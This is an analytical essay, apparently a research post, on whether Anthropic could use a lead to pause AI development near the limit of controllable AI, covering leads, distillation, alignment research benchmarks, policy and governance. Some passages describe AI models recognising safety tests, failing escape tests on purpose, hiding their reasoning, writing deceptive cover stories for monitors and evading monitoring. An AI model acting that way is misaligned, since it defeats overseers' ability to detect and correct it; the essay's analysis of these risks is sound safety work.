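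OpenAI's pauses didn't halt everything, and Anthropic had also paused some training in August. RogerDearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, thinks OpenAI's safety problems this autumn slowed it by around the same amount as Anthropic's six-week delay. OpenAI's partial pauses lasted 25 days, about 60% as long. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay really set it back by two or three days, about 6% of the delay's length. If the same ratio held for OpenAI, its pauses would have set it back by a day and a half, which would hardly change the lead.

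Anthropic has also promised that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future ones more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. Häggström reasons that if AI gets out of human control six generations from now, the waits will have given humanity at most 6 × 14 = 84 extra days.

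That is very little time for humanity, but it is nearly three times the lead CA23 predicts for Anthropic. Häggström's sum assumes that research stops during the waits, but Anthropic's researchers would carry on with the previous model. If that model doubles the speed of research and the new one triples it, the researchers make 28 days' worth of progress in a 14-day wait instead of 42. Making up the other 14 days' worth at triple speed takes just under five days. Six such waits would still set Anthropic back 28 days, almost the whole of a one-month lead.

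Amodei proposes a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. On the same assumptions, a company that waited alone would lose 20 to 30 days of its lead each time, so a one-month lead would be gone by the second generation. Companies would keep their leads if they all had to wait, which explains why Amodei wants a law and hasn't adopted the longer wait unilaterally. Häggström doesn't accept that as an excuse. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

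### Distillation and theft

Rivals can also shorten a lead by learning from the leader's models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer gets much of the benefit of the stronger model's training without working out how to do that training itself.

In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says Chinese developers have far less computing power than they need to keep up. It says they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and by distilling American models on a large scale, and it thinks stopping both might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from this, so its estimate deserves some caution.

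RogerDearnaley believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result. The jump from 3 points to 12 on the Intelligence Index doesn't clearly confirm this, because it came with a new set of tests.

Rivals can distill only models they can query. Anthropic could therefore protect its lead before a pause by keeping its best model for its own staff. But it would lose the revenue from selling that model at a time when it has to pay for a great deal of computing power.

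A thief can steal the weights of unreleased models too. The thief would immediately match Anthropic, but would still need chips to run the model and build on it, and might have fewer than Anthropic. Suppose the thief had a fifth of Anthropic's computing power and made progress at a fifth of Anthropic's speed. In an ordinary race, it would soon fall behind again. But if Anthropic paused at the time of the theft, then four weeks later the thief would be ahead by almost a week of Anthropic's normal progress. The thief would also have the most capable AI that Anthropic knew how to control, and might not know how to control it.

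RogerDearnaley points out that once developers block distillation, theft becomes more attractive to a rival that wants to keep up, so protecting the weights becomes more urgent. Anthropic's six-week delay is partly for this purpose.

### Pausing with others

The most promising way to get a pause of more than a month is for the other leading developers to stop too. The length of the pause then depends on what Alexander calls the joint lead, rather than on Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

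An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI alone might add little to Anthropic's lead, because Google is close behind. In mid-November, Google's highest-scoring model on the Intelligence Index was Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60. If OpenAI joined a pause and Google didn't, Anthropic's lead over its nearest active rival would grow only from about three points to five. Kan and colleagues have since described another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, as an impressive improvement, though still overrated.

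If Google also joined, and no other American company was close enough to matter, China would set the limit. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, gave a lower estimate on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

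Mantell and Stewart reported in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That estimate covers only one field and was made before Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi model, so it and Raschka's could both be right. Neither estimate covers Chinese models whose weights are secret, which could be less far behind.

If careful building and a pivotal act again take 28 days, a joint lead of three months would allow a pause of about two months, and a lead of six months would allow about five. Either would be far better than two days, and neither requires Anthropic to be ahead of OpenAI. CA23's claim is therefore a strong objection to a plan in which Anthropic pauses alone, but a much weaker one to Alexander's version, in which the careful companies pause together.

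Getting them to do it is difficult. Even Irving, who supports conditional pauses, warns that they require companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to do. For example, if OpenAI said it had stopped its large training runs but kept buying chips, Anthropic would have to decide whether the chips were for customers or for a secret run. With a four-week lead, it would have less than a month to find out.

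## Could a short pause make the next systems safe?

CA23 lists the short lead under "Problems with burning the lead at max-controllable AI". A longer lead would remove that problem, but Anthropic would still have to use the pause to learn how to align much stronger systems, largely from an AI that it can control but has no good reason to trust.

### Research that is hard to check

If Anthropic asks its best AI for a faster way to train models, someone can run the AI's code and measure whether training takes fewer hours, so the AI's motives hardly matter. If Anthropic instead asks for a training method that will keep a far more capable successor honest, nobody can try the method on that successor until it exists. Even then, a successor that wanted to deceive its developer would try to pass the honesty tests.

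Much safety research has this problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives two examples: researchers often have to forecast the risks of AI systems that nobody has built, and to detect deception they have to work out what a model believes and intends.

Even an AI that isn't deliberately sabotaging research can give bad help. If its training rewarded work that graders liked, it may have learned to write research that convinces reviewers, whether or not the research is right. Control measures such as firewalls do little to stop convincing research that is wrong.

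The best reply is that people can check an AI's work without trusting the AI. A company can have one model criticize another's proposals, or plant errors in the research and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 45 out of 50, the company has learned something about how well they find errors. But the company can only plant errors that someone there has thought of, and the errors that survive in an AI's persuasive work will tend to be the ones its reviewers find hardest to see.

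### Can AI do the research?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence. It tests how well models choose experiments and learn from the results, a skill the paper calls experimental research taste. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.

The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. This keeps programming skill out of the comparison. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a common AI chip, or after 120 hours in all.

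Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier on that task is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an average multiplier of 2.3 at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 is probably better than the experts, but how much better is unclear. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

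If alignment research were like these tasks, a multiplier of 2.3 would turn 30 days of experiments into 69 days' worth. If the multiplier then kept doubling every three months, it would reach about 37 after another year, which is a strong argument for pausing late.

But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how quickly each model reached them, and found no acceleration. Those scores have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. So models are rapidly getting better at matching an expert's result with less computing, but are improving much more slowly at surpassing it. The success of a pause may depend on models surpassing experts, because no human expert knows how to align a superintelligence.

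The tasks are also designed to be easy to check. After each experiment that produces something to score, the model receives its score and can adjust its next attempt. Capability research often provides a score like this, but the hardest alignment questions don't. An AI with these strengths might therefore speed up the race more than the safety work. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a substitution they call naive, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

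Baig and colleagues tested how well models judge safety research, where there is no score to consult. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. In the final test, a model has to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. In all of these pairs, the researchers felt confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

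Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give about 50%, and the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so Fable 5's result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The study dates from August, so it doesn't include Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, which may well do better.

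The human results are also worrying. The researchers' agreement was only about 53% before they talked to one another. Discussing the proposals and keeping only the confident judgements raised it to 68%. Some of the disagreement came from misreading a proposal, but some was about how well a technique would work. During a pause, Anthropic's staff would have to judge many such proposals quickly, and the AI writing them might be better than the staff at sounding right.

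Epoch AI's hand-graded tests of its own staff's work fall between these two benchmarks. No model met Epoch's standard for employees, but Hong found that two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad trait in an AI that has to review other AIs' research.

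Two November studies of other fields reached different conclusions about where models are weak at research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from papers available in 2025, then compared them with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This comparison penalizes originality, because a good idea that nobody published counts as a miss.

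These results suggest that AI could already do much of the experimental work in a pause, but people would still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, which would limit the speedup. If AI does half of the work ten times faster and people do the other half at normal speed, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the usual time. A 30-day pause then gives about 55 days' worth of research. If AI does 90% of the work at that speed, the same pause gives about 158 days' worth. Better judgement in the AI would therefore add far more to a short pause than faster coding would.

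### Does alignment training carry over?

A method developed during the pause has to work on systems that didn't exist when researchers tested it. The closest available evidence comes from tests of whether alignment training changes a model's behaviour in situations unlike those it trained on.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that some of it does. They tested older Claude models on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation oneself. Training on stories about AIs that behave well, and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), also helped.

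They also tried training directly on cases like those in the test, which improved the models' scores on the test but not their results on separate audits. This is a serious risk for a company in a hurry. If a model fails a safety test three weeks into a four-week pause, the quickest fix is to train it on similar cases and run the test again, which would raise the score but might not make the model safer.

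For the same reason, an improved score is hard to interpret on its own. Mythos 5.1's perfect result on Anthropic's escape test could mean that it has better aims than Mythos 5, or that it has learned to behave well in situations that resemble the test.

Jack Lindsey was gloomier in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

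The two accounts are compatible. Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour seems to carry over further than drilling it on examples, though much current training still doesn't carry over far. A company could use a pause to find out which methods do. But all of this evidence comes from models that people can still study and correct. Nobody has yet shown that a method that works on these models will also work on a system that understands its developers' tests better than the developers do.

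### Decades or a year?

*Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* started the most useful argument about how long a pause would need to be. Its author, Raemon, thinks that aligning superintelligence could take 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. Adding researchers or computing power doesn't shorten such work much. Raemon takes the idea from Nate Soares (So8res). Some problems require one person to think deeply and bring many ideas together, which has historically taken decades.

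Raemon also thinks the work calls for "extreme philosophical competence", because developers have to give an AI an abstract aim that stays fixed as its understanding of the world changes. For example, developers might train an AI to protect people's lives when every person has one body. If the AI later learns to copy minds into computers, it has to decide whether deleting a copy is killing. Its training never covered that question, so its earlier good behaviour is little evidence of how it will decide. Philosophers haven't settled questions like this in thousands of years, and a superintelligence would act on its answer everywhere at once.

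The post counts on AI to help, but Raemon worries that working with language models could make researchers worse at these problems. In Raemon's experience, using the models nudges people towards problems that models are good at solving. TasteVal and TASTE, both published more than a year later, make this worry more plausible. A team under time pressure will be tempted to work on whatever its AI does well, which seems to be tasks whose results can be scored.

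Drake Thomas of Anthropic suggested to Raemon a more hopeful possibility, in which alignment proceeds in small steps. Perhaps an AI with an IQ of 150 can help align one with an IQ of 155, in a way that people can clearly see is good, and that AI can then help align one with an IQ of 160. The developer would never have to align a superintelligence directly. Thomas asked where this process would fail. Raemon found the point reasonable and didn't know of a thorough answer from the pessimists, but was still quite worried.

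Even some optimists at Anthropic accept that alignment could take years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds later revised the 5% estimate for a pause of ten years or more to between 2% and 5%, but added that there might be a much higher chance that aligning superintelligence will take years or more of serial research using models stronger than those of 2025.

In a reply to Raemon in the comments, Greenblatt estimated about a 5% chance that alignment needs decades, but said that raising this to 15% or even 50% wouldn't much change the right strategy. A 20-year pause is far harder to get than a one-year pause, so it makes sense to work on what can be done in one year.

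Greenblatt thinks people can safely leave the alignment of vastly superhuman AI to an earlier AI if they can build one that faithfully pursues their interests, even on long, vague tasks they can't check. The people who build it may not need the great philosophical skill that it may need to align its successors.

To get there, Greenblatt would collect cases where misalignment arose naturally in training, test countermeasures on them and keep the countermeasures that worked. Greenblatt guesses that if researchers tried random combinations of promising countermeasures, they would probably find one that worked within 32 tries. At three weeks per experiment, 32 tries in a row would take almost two years. Running many at once would be much faster, but a month would allow only one full round.

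The approach also depends on detecting misalignment, which Greenblatt says is probably the central difficulty. A countermeasure might turn misalignment that researchers can see into a kind they can't. Greenblatt thinks careful study of the tests and countermeasures should help. Raemon answered that this kind of study requires philosophical competence, and bet that Anthropic's decision-makers don't have enough of it.

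Their positions moved closer together. Greenblatt accepted that careful conceptual thinking might be necessary and that Anthropic's leaders might fail badly at it, but did not accept that it was likely to take decades. Raemon suggested that human-level AI could shorten a 10-to-30-year pause to between three and ten years.

Their remaining disagreement hardly matters for CA23's plan, because both want far more time than Anthropic is likely to have. Lifland doubts that even Amodei's extra year or two would be enough. Lifland writes that the AI Futures Project doesn't think the world is "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. This judgment takes into account the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, which Lifland calls "nebulous".

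Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in March 2026 that in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives and keeps its power only if AI development slows enough to give alignment research significantly more time.

The argument that a month could be enough depends mostly on alignment being easier than these people think. In Part 2, Amodei presents safety largely as a matter of building AI carefully. Mowshowitz calls this view the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. If the view is right, a careful company will have done most of the safety work before the pause begins, and a few weeks of final checks might be enough.

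### What would one month buy?

Greenblatt guessed that the risk from misalignment would be about 40% with a token effort at safety and 20% with a well-run one-year pause. Greenblatt had "very low confidence" in these numbers, which assume a moderately competent company that takes the danger somewhat seriously. The pause is measured by the resources devoted to safety, so two years in which half of the company's researchers and computing power go to safety would count as a one-year pause, if they came at around the time AI could fully automate AI research.

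If every month reduced the risk by the same amount, one month would reduce it by 20 / 12, or about 1.7 percentage points. If each month instead removed the same fraction of the remaining risk, the risk would be multiplied by 0.5^(1/12), or about 0.944, each month. The first month would then reduce it slightly more, from 40% to 37.8%.

The true curve could be much steeper or flatter at the start. In the table, the fast start assumes progress grows with the square root of time, and the slow start assumes it grows with the square of time. All four curves reach Greenblatt's 20-point reduction after a year.

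| Shape of progress | Reduction after 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast start | 5.8 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Same fraction each month | 2.2 points | 6.4 points | 20 points |
| Straight line | 1.7 points | 5 points | 20 points |
| Slow start | 0.1 points | 1.3 points | 20 points |

The company could plausibly make fast progress at first if it has a backlog of obvious safety work. It could repair training tasks that reward cheating, run tests it had designed but lacked the chips to run, and read transcripts nobody had time to read. AI is good at much of this work, so a month might be enough to finish most of it.

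Progress could plausibly be slow at first because people need time to change jobs and learn new ones, and because the first big experiment might not finish until the third week. A partial solution may also be worth very little. If a company learns in a month that its method fails but not how to fix it, the next system is no safer unless the company is willing to keep waiting. A company that was already careful would have done the easy work before the pause, so it would gain less from the first month than Greenblatt's token-effort company.

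If alignment needs ten years of serial work, all four curves are too optimistic. On the straight line, the two-day pause that a 30-day lead allowed in the earlier example would reduce the risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Even 1.7 percentage points matter a lot when the risk is human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and almost anyone would accept a month's delay for that improvement if the delay had no other effect. But Anthropic could lose its lead during a month's pause. In RogerDearnaley's figures, the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic finishes first and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic would certainly finish first without a pause, and a month's pause would raise the 80% to 81.7%, the pause is worthwhile only if it adds less than about eight percentage points to the chance that a rival wins. If Anthropic's lead is under a month, the pause would probably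 add far more than that.

Combining two people's guesses like this is crude, and the conclusion depends on the rival being much worse. If the rival's chance were 78%, Anthropic could accept an extra 46-point risk of losing. But the calculation does show that the stronger the reason for Anthropic to win the race, the harder it is to justify using up its whole lead for a small improvement in safety.

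Someone who thinks misalignment is less likely would expect a pause to lower the risk by fewer percentage points. In the same 2025 discussion, Greenblatt guessed that Amodei and Kaplan put the risk at about a fifth of Greenblatt's own figure. If a year's pause would also halve this lower risk, from 8% to 4%, each month would reduce it by a third of a percentage point, assuming the reduction is spread evenly over the year.

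Greenblatt didn't expect a pause at the end to be the most important part of Anthropic's contribution. Greenblatt's median guess in 2025 was that Anthropic would be three months behind, so it would have no lead to use for a pause. In that case, how well the company chose its safety research and assigned its staff would matter more than whether it stopped at the right moment.

Amodei's proposed legal waiting period might be a better way to gain time for safety research, because safety researchers could start using a new model at once while capability researchers waited. Lifland estimates from modelling that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the first by about two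 weeks and the second by about four weeks if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff.

These delays aren't directly comparable to Greenblatt's pause, because capability researchers would keep working with older models. But they suit Thomas's ladder better than a single stop, since researchers would get time with each new model before it helped build the next.

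## Would Anthropic know when to stop, and would it stop?

A pause helps only if Anthropic starts it before losing control of its models. The company has to recognise the most capable AI it can control while competing to build something stronger, then give up its lead because of that judgement. CA23 follows its object-level objections with meta-level criticisms, and this part of the plan is an obvious place to apply them. Other writers have doubted both that Anthropic could recognise the limit and that it would stop there.

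If Anthropic has a 70% chance of recognising the limit in time and a 70% chance of then stopping, it has a 49% chance of doing both. The two chances are also connected, because a company that would lose a lot by stopping has a motive to read unclear evidence as reassuring.

### Can anyone measure the limit?

When Raemon and Greenblatt debated the length of a pause on LessWrong in 2025, another commenter argued that nobody can yet tell how dangerous a model is. Developers judge models largely by their behaviour, and the same behaviour can have several causes. If a model writes code with a security hole, it may have done so on purpose or by mistake. If it completes a dangerous task, it may be able to do so reliably or may have been lucky.

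The commenter expected this problem to get worse as models became more capable, and thought no test result available at the time came close to showing "we're reasonably sure this is safe". Anthropic's decisions would therefore rest mostly on its employees' intuitions.

Passing a safety test can be weak evidence that a model is controllable. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is beyond its control, and that a controllable model would pass its safety tests 95% of the time. If an uncontrollable model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the new model is uncontrollable from 10% to about 1%. But if an uncontrollable model can recognise tests and behave well during them, it might pass 80% of the time, and a pass would then lower that chance only to about 8.6%.

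Anthropic doesn't know which of these cases it is in. It can train models to misbehave and count how many its tests catch, but those models may be easier to catch than one that became dangerous on its own. Reports from inside the companies point towards the worse case. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

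The commenter's argument works better against claims that a model is aligned than against claims that it is under control. A developer can test control without knowing what the model wants, by telling a copy of it to try as hard as possible to escape and seeing whether the barriers hold. But a model planning to escape later could fail on purpose. A successful escape therefore proves the barriers are inadequate, while a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that they are adequate. So Anthropic is more likely to find out that it has passed the limit than that it is getting close. Outside testers have also found ways for agents to evade AI companies' monitoring systems.

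Anthropic now assesses catastrophic risk in Risk Reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers what the reports should contain, what the company may redact, and how outsiders review them. According to Mowshowitz's October summary, METR questioned the methodology of this work but affirmed that the risk was low.

That is good news about Anthropic's current models, but CA23's plan needs a method that will detect when the risk is no longer low. A flawed method can correctly rate weak models as low-risk for years, then give dangerous models the same rating.

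### Whose judgement counts?

In March 2023, Anthropic said it should act as if alignment might be extremely hard unless it had enough evidence otherwise. If alignment did prove that hard, the company's role would be to "sound the alarm" and help the world prevent the development of dangerous AI. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum later asked how Anthropic, as an institution, would learn that alignment was this hard. The critic had seen no public answer.

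The people who find the evidence may also disagree with the people who decide what to do about it. Greenblatt guessed that Amodei and Kaplan put the risk from misalignment at a fifth of Greenblatt's own figure, and thought they considered the risks from totalitarian regimes about twice as bad as Greenblatt did. Opinionated staff on the alignment science team were probably closer to Greenblatt's view.

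Suppose everyone at Anthropic agrees to stop if the next model has more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The alignment staff read the test results and put the chance at 10%. The leaders read the same results and put it at 2%. The staff would stop and the leaders would carry on, although nobody has hidden anything or broken a promise.

Raemon thought this was the real problem, because the outcome ultimately depends on whether the leaders go ahead with the next training run. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the leaders, who have to decide which experts to trust when the experts disagree wildly.

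Amodei may have moved closer to the alignment staff since then. In July 2025 he said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. By September 2026 he was warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic once had a rule meant to limit its leaders' discretion. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

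The rule set in advance what Anthropic would do after deciding that a model had reached the next level. It couldn't solve the measurement problem, since somebody still had to make that decision.

Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 and again in March and May 2025. The Effective Altruism Forum critic complained that Anthropic had quietly dropped smaller commitments in these revisions, including one to plan for a pause.

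Anthropic made a large change to its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) said the new version aimed to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.0 also includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

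Anthropic's main argument was that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the world could become less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor reported that a member of Anthropic's board said the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

The board member's comparison to Odysseus works against the argument. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he wouldn't be able to resist the Sirens once he heard them. An AI company in the last months of a race would face a similar temptation, and a rule written years earlier is useful because it doesn't depend on what the company's leaders think by then.

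A fixed rule can also be a bad one. If Anthropic had set its thresholds too low in 2023, it might have had to stop over a harmless model while a less careful company took the lead. Flexibility is valuable if the people using it have good judgement and want to stop when they should, but both are in doubt.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

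The argument about weaker developers setting the pace is a good one against a long pause by one company, but it is weaker against a short pause, because rivals can't set the pace until they catch up. Anthropic could accept the argument and still stop until a rival catches up, then restart, which is the pause CA23 describes. Under the old rule, Anthropic would have had to stay stopped if its safeguards still weren't ready, whereas the reasoning it gave in February would give it a case for restarting without them.

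Around the time of the rewrite, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single AI company could slow down without regulation. Anthropic has since delayed some of its training twice, so small unilateral delays are evidently possible.

### Who could make Anthropic stop?

Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and public companies usually have to answer to investors who want growth. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. It also makes any slowdown beyond embedded evaluators depend on the rest of the industry. A late pause would therefore interrupt the work that Anthropic has told investors its business depends on.

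But investors couldn't vote to end such a pause. Anthropic created the founders' special share partly to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The table shows how the company divides the votes.

| Who | Voting power | What they could do about a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholders, including the public | 49.9% of general votes | Sell their shares, but not outvote the founders |
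| The seven founders, through one special share | 50.1% of general votes | Elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | Choose directors who would insist on stopping |
| Employees | Votes on a few limited matters | Join the founders in overruling the Trust |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google, through non-voting shares | None, except where the law requires it | Apply commercial pressure |

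Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven founders control the founders' share, because it votes as a majority of them decides. If most of them can't agree, its vote follows the split among ordinary shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company. The Trust's power over the board has no expiry date.

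This arrangement protects the founders' decision whether they want to pause or race. Ordinary shareholders would have as little power to stop recursive self-improvement out of fear as to speed it up out of greed.

The Trust is the main check on the founders. Its special share gives it no vote on general matters, so it would have to act through the directors it chooses. In October it had a vacant seat and four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They might be very good at resisting commercial pressure, but they would depend on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators to tell them that the company had reached the limit of control.

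Others have always been able to override the trustees. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original safeguard, which let a supermajority of stockholders override them and required a larger supermajority over time. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the arrangement. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as now letting the founders and employees overrule the Trust together. If he is right, the trustees could force a stop against the founders' wishes only if enough employees refused to side with the founders.

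### Money and the will to stop

Employees and founders have a lot to lose from a long pause. The 2025 commenter pointed out that Anthropic's staff, including those who evaluate the risks, own equity, and that a pause of months or years could put the company out of business. When the evidence is unclear, people in that position can sincerely convince themselves that they should continue.

According to Lichtenberg's figures, each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies that each founder owns roughly 1.4%. At a company value of $1 trillion, each founder's stake would be worth about $14 billion. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave about $2.8 billion. The pledge makes personal greed a less convincing explanation of what they do, although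 they may care as much about the company's success as about their own wealth.

Anthropic could easily afford a short pause. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that the company had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It could keep selling its existing models for a month while its researchers worked on alignment. A year-long pause would be far more dangerous, because customers could move to better models from rivals while Anthropic still had to pay for roughly $800 billion of computing power. So the company's finances don't rule out the pause CA23 expects, but would make it hard to extend if the research went badly.

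### What has Anthropic given up so far?

In an October criticism, Nathan Calvin tried to work out what kind of company Anthropic had become. Calvin listed nine items, from a chip-design team to the draft federal bill. The most relevant here is the February rewrite of the RSP, which Calvin says abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risks.

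In his reply, Amodei defends the rewrite as necessary flexibility. He agrees that Anthropic could have handled the letter to Congress, the "second place" remark and the bill better. Mowshowitz has the impression that Amodei doesn't think this is obviously too many errors, since a company that never made any would probably be too cautious.

Amodei links again to his list of costly safety choices in Part 2, where he writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Mowshowitz quotes this passage. But CA23's plan uses up a technical lead rather than a commercial one, and a company can lose customers and still have the best model. The table shows whether some of Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic was willing to fall behind technically.

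| Choice | Main cost to Anthropic | Does it show readiness to give up a technical lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering biology requests very aggressively | Customers with legitimate requests | Hardly, since research on new models continues |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Revenue | No, and it may help protect the lead |
| Supporting export controls | Goodwill in the industry | No, since they slow Chinese rivals |
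| Backing SB 53 | Political risk | Slightly, though the law also binds rivals |
| Clashing with the US Department of War | Government business and goodwill | Slightly, since it defied a powerful customer |
| Giving about 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Wealth for other shareholders | No |
| Delaying Mythos | Revenue and time on the market | Somewhat, unless staff used it for research meanwhile |

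The list is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for things it believes in. Several of the choices were expensive, and it is hard to explain them all as marketing. But the list is weak evidence about a late pause. The August training pause and the six-week delay are more relevant, because both held back some work on new models. However, OpenAI also paused some training in August, and the six-week delay may slow Anthropic's progress very little.

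A harder test would be for Anthropic to stop while it expected a less careful rival to overtake it. It hasn't publicly done so yet, and its reasons for rewriting the RSP suggest it would consider that a mistake.

### Employees who think the limit is close

Mills's Axios report of 24 November drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. In internal tests, the strongest models have been difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

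If that is true of Anthropic, the company may already have reached the point where CA23 expects it to pause. The report is not conclusive, because its sources are anonymous and come from more than one company, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. A model that escapes from a deliberately difficult test might also still be controllable in ordinary use.

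The report suggests some employees can notice a problem without a perfect test. Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". Anthropic released another frontier model in November and then delayed the next pretraining run, so it slowed down after the warning but didn't stop.

The employees mainly doubt their leaders. Staff with direct knowledge of the issue told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees of frontier companies said executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become. This resembles the disagreement Greenblatt described a year earlier, though by late 2026 Amodei was publicly asking for a slower pace.

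One proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it wouldn't be a pause in CA23's sense, because Anthropic could still use such a model to build its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson seemed to accept part of this objection, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for its own use of models.

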